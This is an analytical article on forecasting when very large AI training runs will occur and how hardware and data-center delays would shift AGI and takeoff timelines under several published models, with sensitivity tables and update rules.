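The median date for a run is September 2030, ten months after the fourfold date. The chance of a run is 10 percent by April 2029 and 80 percent by January 2032. The forecast has no useful upper limit because the last scenario puts a tenth of the probability in the mid-2030s.

Epoch AI published a range like this when it projected how many notable models would pass given compute thresholds by 2030. It built conservative and aggressive alternatives to its median projection by changing three inputs: spending on the largest run, the number of models released each year and how many of those models come close to the largest.

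### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and shows how far the date moves.

| Input | Range tested | Dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 5 to 2.5 | March 2029 to January 2032 | 34 months |
| Starting value | 3 times higher to 3 times lower | January 2029 to August 2030 | 19 months |
| Slip in every planned year | 0 to 3 months | November 2029 to December 2030 | 13 months |
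| One-time delay | 0 to 12 months | November 2029 to November 2030 | 12 months |
| Start of a slowdown to 2.5-fold growth | December 2026 or July 2025 | April 2031 or January 2032 | 9 months |
| Target | 10²⁹ or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | May or November 2029 | 6 months |

The growth factor matters most, followed by the starting value, which matters more when growth is slow. A threefold error in the starting value shifts the forecast date by nine and a half months at fourfold annual growth, but by 14 months at 2.5-fold growth.

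The weights matter less than the growth factor. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth delays the median by about four months, to January 2031. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus more on whether developers can keep raising their share of world compute than on exactly when one campus opens.

### A published forecast for comparison

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted in 2026 that OpenAI would have about 2.2 gigawatts of data center capacity operating at the end of 2027. OpenAI had already reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the forecast seems to imply almost no growth for two years.

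The two figures probably count different things. FutureSearch starts from the Abilene campus and adds other sites in the Stargate program and a few foreign partnerships. It says it is unclear whether capacity hosted by Microsoft or CoreWeave should count. At the end of 2025 Abilene had about 0.3 gigawatts running, so roughly 1.6 of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were elsewhere. Adding that 1.6 gigawatts to the forecast gives 3.8 gigawatts, even if nothing outside Stargate grows. That is still below the 5 to 6 gigawatts that some outside analysts expected OpenAI to have a year earlier.

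The forecast may also assume too late a start for construction. FutureSearch dates the announcement of five Stargate sites to May 2026, which leaves 19 months until its deadline. It assumes that construction takes 18 to 36 months. But Epoch AI's timeline for the Shackelford County site begins in August 2025, and in June 2026 Epoch expected the site to have 310,000 H100-equivalents by January 2027.

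FutureSearch lists good arguments for higher and lower values, such as opening sites in stages and long waits for transformers. But it gives a single figure without probabilities, so a reader can't tell how likely it thinks 4 gigawatts is.

### Common errors

Projections that treat announcements as schedules tend to fall at every revision. A forecaster can quickly check an announced date against the start of construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so one promised for the end of 2027 should have broken ground by about November 2025. If it hadn't, meeting the date would require an unusually fast build.

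A forecast that applies an average site's delay to the record site drops whenever any large project is late. If Hyperion slipped by a year, the Cedar Rapids campus would still hold 3.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, according to Epoch's June data, compared with 3.7 million for an on-time Hyperion. The record would be 5 percent lower, which is less than three weeks of growth.

Using the median delay to adjust a total makes the forecast too high when a few delays are very long, even though about half the sites arrive within the time allowed. Epoch's five gigawatt-scale sites had a median delay of four months, but the four with dates were 2, 3½, 4 and 14 months late, an average of nearly six. If compute grows fourfold a year and the sites are equal in size, a four-month delay at every site would cut the four sites' combined compute by 37 percent, while the actual delays cut it by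 43 percent.

Forecasters who never update their projections end up relying on outdated dates. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch now expects the site to be finished in 2028. A forecast that still uses the earlier date counts several million H100-equivalents months too early.

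### When to revise, and by how much

If a new estimate of the largest training run appears, the forecaster can compare it with the fourfold trend:

months behind = 12 × log(trend value ÷ new estimate) ÷ log(4)

A gap of less than about four months is within ordinary dating error and should not change the forecast. A larger gap should change the scenario weights. Each scenario's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the chance of seeing that gap under the scenario, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100 percent.

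A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is a useful test because the scenarios reach it at different times. They reach it in May 2027 with fivefold growth, September 2027 with fourfold growth, March 2028 with the recurring slip, and September or October 2028 in the others. The table shows how the weights change depending on whether such a run appears by the end of March 2028. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

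| Scenario | Weight now | Chance of a 10²⁸ run by then | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth | 10% | 96% | 19% | 1% |
| Fourfold growth | 30% | 87% | 52% | 8% |
| One delay of a year | 15% | 20% | 6% | 25% |
| Slip in every planned year | 15% | 52% | 15% | 15% |
| 2.5-fold growth | 20% | 14% | 6% | 35% |
| Spending levels off | 10% | 14% | 3% | 17% |
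| Median date for 2 × 10²⁹ | September 2030 | | December 2029 | July 2031 |

OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2026 could prompt an earlier revision. Suppose OpenAI has an 80 percent chance of reporting at least 5 gigawatts with fivefold growth, 70 percent with fourfold growth, 50 percent with the recurring slip and 30 percent in the other scenarios. A report of 5 gigawatts or more would then move the median to March 2030, and a lower figure would move it to March 2031. If OpenAI publishes nothing, the weights should stay as they are.

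The forecaster can also use construction starts to revise the forecast. A run that ends in November 2029 would have to begin that February, so a gigawatt site that takes 2.1 years to build would have to break ground by January 2027. If by the spring of 2027 no developer is building sites that could together hold 11 million H100-equivalents, the forecaster should move some weight from fourfold growth to the one-year delay.

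Some checkpoints reveal little about growth. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Starting from Grok 4, even 2.5-fold growth would have reached that size in April 2026, so a "yes" would barely distinguish the scenarios. The question relies on developers' statements or, failing those, outside estimates. If no model has qualified by the deadline, a forecaster should first ask whether developers trained one that large without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate its compute.

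## How a hardware delay changes AGI forecasts

AGI forecasts depend on algorithms as well as compute, and researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait for hardware. A one-year hardware delay therefore usually moves the expected date of AGI by less than a year.

If everything else stays on schedule, a one-time hardware delay can't push AGI back by more than the length of the delay. Suppose all of a developer's hardware arrives a year late from 2027 on. In January 2031 the developer has the chips it planned to have in January 2030, plus an extra year of work on algorithms. It should be at least as far along as it would have been in January 2030 under the old plan. A recurring delay can push AGI back further, and so can a delay that drives investors away.

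How much a hardware delay shifts an AGI forecast depends on how the forecasting model uses compute and on whether the delay comes before or after AI takes over most AI research.

### Reaching a fixed amount of compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She derived the compute required from biology, for example from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation that evolution performed. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains how her model projects the compute available each year:

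effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that spending on one training run could rise to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and that algorithmic efficiency (how much a FLOP achieves relative to 2020) would double every two to three years. All three trends eventually flatten in her model. Her best guess was a 46 percent chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050.

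Late hardware lowers only the physical compute, which is the product of the first two factors. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, then

AGI delay = hardware delay × log(g) ÷ (log(g) + log(a))

At recent rates, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A one-year delay leaves the developer with a quarter of the planned compute, and it takes log(4) ÷ log(12) = 0.56 years, or about 7 months, to make up that factor of 4. A two-year delay sets the developer back about 13 months.

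Long-run growth rates affect AGI forecasts far more than a one-year hardware delay does. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced several of Cotra's inputs on hardware prices, spending and algorithms with the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) from a 2022 tournament. Cotra's model then gave only a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar said some of the tournament's forecasts already looked wrong by 2023. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, a change ten times as long as a one-year hardware delay.

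### Algorithms that depend on compute

Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that it depends on the compute available for experiments, so in their model late hardware slows algorithmic progress too.

They forecast the "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organization METR found that the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If Y is the horizon, C the training compute, E the experiment compute and A the algorithmic efficiency, the model has two equations:

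Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

In the model, the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The parameters λ and β set the strength of these two effects.

For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the second equation have to grow equally fast. That requires

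growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow as fast as the total. The horizon then follows

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Because the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

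The estimates are about 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, so the horizon grows at 0.89 times the rate of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months.

To check that ε is constant, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each use nearly the same algorithms across sizes. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over four orders of magnitude. It leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and the paper does not treat the evidence as decisive.

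In this model, a one-time hardware delay of one year moves every milestone back by about one year, and a two-year delay by about two. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, who can keep working while hardware is late. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, the appendix's figure for OpenAI, and compute growing fourfold, a one-year delay moves milestones back about 10 months and a two-year delay about 21.

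A lasting slowdown, like the one implied by OpenAI's spending forecasts, pushes AGI forecasts back much further than a temporary one. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They took the spending forecasts through 2030 from a September 2025 report in The Information and assumed growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

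| Milestone | Reliability | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, if returns to compute diminish | 50% | 7 years |

Distant milestones move the most, as they do with recurring slips. The last row uses a version in which ε falls as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. These delays come from a projected fall in spending growth, which would break the compute trend, so they don't apply to a cluster that is merely late.

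The projection assumes there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI does AI research and keeps speeding up its own improvement without more hardware. Its results apply only until such a feedback loop begins.

### When AI speeds up its own research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes a mild form of this feedback. The share of research tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, and people concentrate on the rest. Compute is also a direct input to research, so a late cluster both slows algorithmic progress and postpones the date when AI takes over more tasks. The total delay still cannot exceed the hardware delay, because human researchers arrive on schedule.

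The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. The company then automates "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and eventually reaches superintelligence. In the model, progress depends on training compute, experiment compute and labor, and software becomes harder to improve over time.

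The group's change of model between April and December 2025 shows, by one measure, how much hardware affects its forecasts. The median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, moved about five years later. About one of those years came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another came from including experiment compute.

A one-time, one-year hardware delay before the Automated Coder moves the forecast back by about 7 to 10 months. The lower figure applies at first, while software progress continues almost unchanged. It assumes fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithms, and it matches the result in Cotra's model. Later, the missing experiments slow software too. Estimates from the model's developers imply that about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute, and the higher figure assumes that software eventually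 falls behind by 70 percent of the hardware delay. A two-year delay moves the forecast back by 13 to 21 months.

One of the developers also tested a much larger shock, a permanent stop to compute growth. With parameters that put the Automated Coder in 2030, a stop at the start of 2027 postponed it to 2039. A stop at the start of 2029 postponed it by only about a year, to March 2031, because by 2029 much of the remaining software progress depended on research effort that the company already had. The later stop still lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to 4.

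A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project suggests that the window before automation may be short. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already doubled the speed of coding at leading companies, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

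If this estimate is right, a cluster due in 2029 would arrive after the Automated Coder even if on time, so delaying it could affect only the later stages. The estimate relies on company surveys, which probably overstate the speedup. A shortage of compute could also lengthen the doubling time.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy, extends Cotra's approach to the period after automation begins by combining it with economic models of automation (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

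Davidson's tentative median estimate is that this step requires about 3.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 3,000 times) more effective compute. He estimated that effective compute would grow by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year during the step, so it would take about three years. Of that 1.3, more spending contributes 0.3, cheaper compute 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8. For the previous decade, he estimated contributions of 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms.

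By these figures, a hardware delay sets progress back less after automation begins. Before automation, a one-year delay loses 0.6 orders of magnitude, which takes 7 months to recover when total progress is 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. During the transition, the same delay loses 0.5, which takes about 5 months to recover when total progress is 1.3 a year. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace with less hardware. If AI researchers need the missing chips for their experiments, the setback is longer.

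The effect of a hardware delay also depends on how much compute AGI requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports that if the requirement were 10³¹ FLOP, he would give a 40 percent chance that the transition takes less than a year. A hardware delay that began after such a short transition would not affect it.

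### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a company would slow down if it lost 90 percent of its research compute. It compared two companies that reach the same capability and then stop adding hardware, one with a tenth of the other's research compute. The company with less compute took about six times as long to reach later milestones, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

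The slowdown is less than tenfold because software can partly replace hardware. A tenfold cut in experiment compute means fewer experiments, but by the model's estimate it reduces research effort only about 2.5-fold. With less training compute, the company also needs better software to reach any given capability, and better software is harder to find. The slowdown would be close to 2.5-fold if improvements hardly became harder to find as software advanced, and would approach tenfold if they became much harder.

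The analysis also changes how earlier models combine hardware and software. Those models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency, as if each new algorithm also improved past training runs. Dividing that total by ten would imply that the company's best model had suddenly become worse, even though the company still has it. Leaving the total alone would let the company benefit from new algorithms without using any compute to apply them. The modified version therefore applies each algorithm only to training done after its discovery. The AI Futures Project made a similar change in its mid-2026 update, which slowed its projected takeoff somewhat.

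In this model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold. The slowdown is approximately a power of the cut, with an exponent of log₁₀(6) ≈ 0.78. If planned compute grows fourfold a year, a one-year delay leaves the company with a quarter of the compute it planned and slows progress by a factor of 4^0.78 ≈ 2.9. The company then makes about four months of planned progress in the twelve months before the cluster arrives, so it ends up about 8 months late. A two-year delay leaves it with a sixteenth of the planned compute and makes it about 21 months late.

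This is somewhat optimistic because progress first slows by the full factor of 4 and then partly recovers. The table compares the models, with calculated delays rounded to the nearest month.

| Model | When the hardware is late | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, at recent growth rates | Before the compute threshold | 7 months | 13 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute only | Before research automation | 12 months | 24 months |
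| Whitfill and colleagues, with researchers | Before research automation | 10 months | 21 months |
| AI Futures Model | Before the Automated Coder | 7–10 months | 13–21 months |
| AI Futures Model, scaled from the tenfold cut | After the Automated Coder | 8 months | 21 months |
| Davidson | Before AI does 20 percent of tasks | 7 months | 14 months |
| Davidson | Between 20 and 100 percent | 5 months | 9 months |

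In the AI Futures Model, a one-year hardware delay adds about the same number of months before and after the Automated Coder milestone, but the later stage is much shorter, so the delay lengthens it by a much larger proportion. Eight extra months would lengthen the 1.3-year takeoff in the developer's test by about half.

### The dispute over compute and software progress

The AI Futures Model and Davidson's takeoff model differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much software progress depends on hardware. Once millions of AI researchers exist, late chips matter little if those researchers can improve algorithms with few experiments, but they delay every idea if each one needs a large experiment.

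Economists often describe such a relationship with a production function that has constant elasticity of substitution:

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

Compute, labor and speed are measured relative to today's levels. The parameter ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. When ρ is below zero, research has a top speed that no amount of labor can exceed. Epoch AI has argued that AI research probably has such a limit. As an example, it cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which gives a top speed of about six times today's.

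Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the top speed is about 32 times today's. His main reasons are these:

- Economists measured ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
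- Their estimates cover adding more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Estimates over longer periods give a ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whichever input is plentiful.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.

A skeptic could reply that experiments on small models are not enough, because some ideas work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies this as a crux of the debate. If the most important algorithmic advances need a lot of compute to show their value, limited hardware could prevent a fast takeoff. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past decade, so there have been fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs, yet algorithmic progress has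 not slowed.

That is good evidence that researchers don't need many full-scale experiments, but weaker evidence that they could do without more compute, because the total compute available for experiments was growing quickly over the same decade.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress accelerates after full automation. In the AI Futures Model's median case, by contrast, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improves, but the doublings get faster in 38 percent of its simulations.

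The dispute matters less for estimating a hardware delay than for predicting an intelligence explosion. The table shows how much research slows, according to the production function, when compute is a quarter of the planned amount.

| ρ | Top speed with unlimited labor | Slowdown with today's labor | Slowdown with 1,000 times today's labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 2.1× | 3.1× |
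| −0.4 | 6× | 2.2× | 3.8× |

With today's labor, losing three-quarters of the compute halves research speed whatever the value of ρ. After automation, the slowdown ranges from twofold to nearly fourfold, depending on ρ. Even with no hard limit on speed, the missing chips would have made research faster. A forecaster who agrees with Davidson should therefore reduce the effect of a late cluster during takeoff but not set it to zero.

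### Delays in the years when AGI is likely

A shift of several months can change the chance of AGI by a given date a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much probability lies just before that date. A 2023 model from Epoch AI is a useful example because its forecast is so uneven. Like Cotra's, it compares the effective compute available with an uncertain requirement. It gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100, with a median of 2029. (Epoch described these as the results of extending trends, not as its overall view.)

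If every date in that forecast moved back a year, the chance by 2030 would fall from 57 percent to about 50, the current figure for 2029. The chance by 2050 would fall by only about one percentage point, because the forecast rises just 28 points between 2030 and 2050. The same delay therefore matters about five times as much for a decision that depends on the chance by 2030 as for one that depends on the chance by 2050.

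Hardware affects AI progress with a lag, so a one-year cluster delay in 2027 may have its largest effect in 2028 or 2029. The delay makes little difference if AGI was likely to arrive before then, but it could push AGI back by most of a year if AGI was likely in 2029 or 2030.

The effect of a hardware delay is worth comparing with how much forecasts move for other reasons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. That shift is larger than the effect of a one-year hardware delay in any model in the comparison, and it went in the opposite direction.

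### Lower yearly chances after 2030

Rapid compute growth before 2030 also reduces the yearly chance of AGI afterward. Epoch's 2023 figures imply the following average yearly chances of transformative AI, given that it has not yet arrived.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average yearly chance if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 57% | 11% |
| 2030–2050 | 28% | 5% |
| 2050–2100 | 6% | 1% |

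Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, so each increase in effective compute gives developers another chance to have enough. They pass many possible requirements each year while compute grows fast, and fewer once spending reaches its limit. Not reaching AGI by 2030 would also be evidence that the requirement is high, which lowers the chance of reaching it in each later year.

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an online essay, calculates that the compute of the leading training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Continuing at that rate would require a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion system in 2030. The essay argues that companies probably can't pay for the 2030 system unless AI has transformed the economy by then. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

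The effect of a hardware delay on the chance of AGI depends on whether algorithmic progress needs compute. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, growth in effective compute slows from about 1.0 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, growth slows to about 0.3. For a forecaster who thinks each additional order of magnitude is equally likely to be enough for AGI, the probability added each year falls by 40 percent in the first case and by more than 70 percent in the second.

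The yearly chance of AGI may decline only gradually in the early 2030s. One commenter on the essay expected compute to keep growing about 1.56-fold a year because chip production would still expand. Another guessed that a sharp compute slowdown by 2029 would not obviously slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because researchers would still be finding better ways to use existing hardware. Strong revenue could also keep spending growing past 2029, and the leading companies' revenue rose much faster than expected in 2026.

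The yearly chance of arrival also declines more mildly in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Under one forecaster's parameters, the mid-2026 model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. This is about a 30 percent chance each year before 2030 and 20 percent a year afterward, if it has not already arrived. The forecaster thought the model was overconfident and lowered the 2030 and 2035 probabilities to 60 and 80 percent. In discussing an earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project explained that slower growth in compute and staff further ahead spreads the remaining probability over more years.

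The effect of a hardware delay on AGI forecasts depends on what ends the spending boom. If companies stop increasing spending when a training system reaches a certain cost, a one-year delay makes the boom end a year later, and some of the chance of AGI moves from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. But if investors lose patience on a fixed date, say the end of 2029, the delay removes a year of fast growth from the boom. Compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year, so the developer needs 3.8 years to make up the missing factor of 3.55. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, AGI would be about 11 months late. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, it would be nearly four years late.
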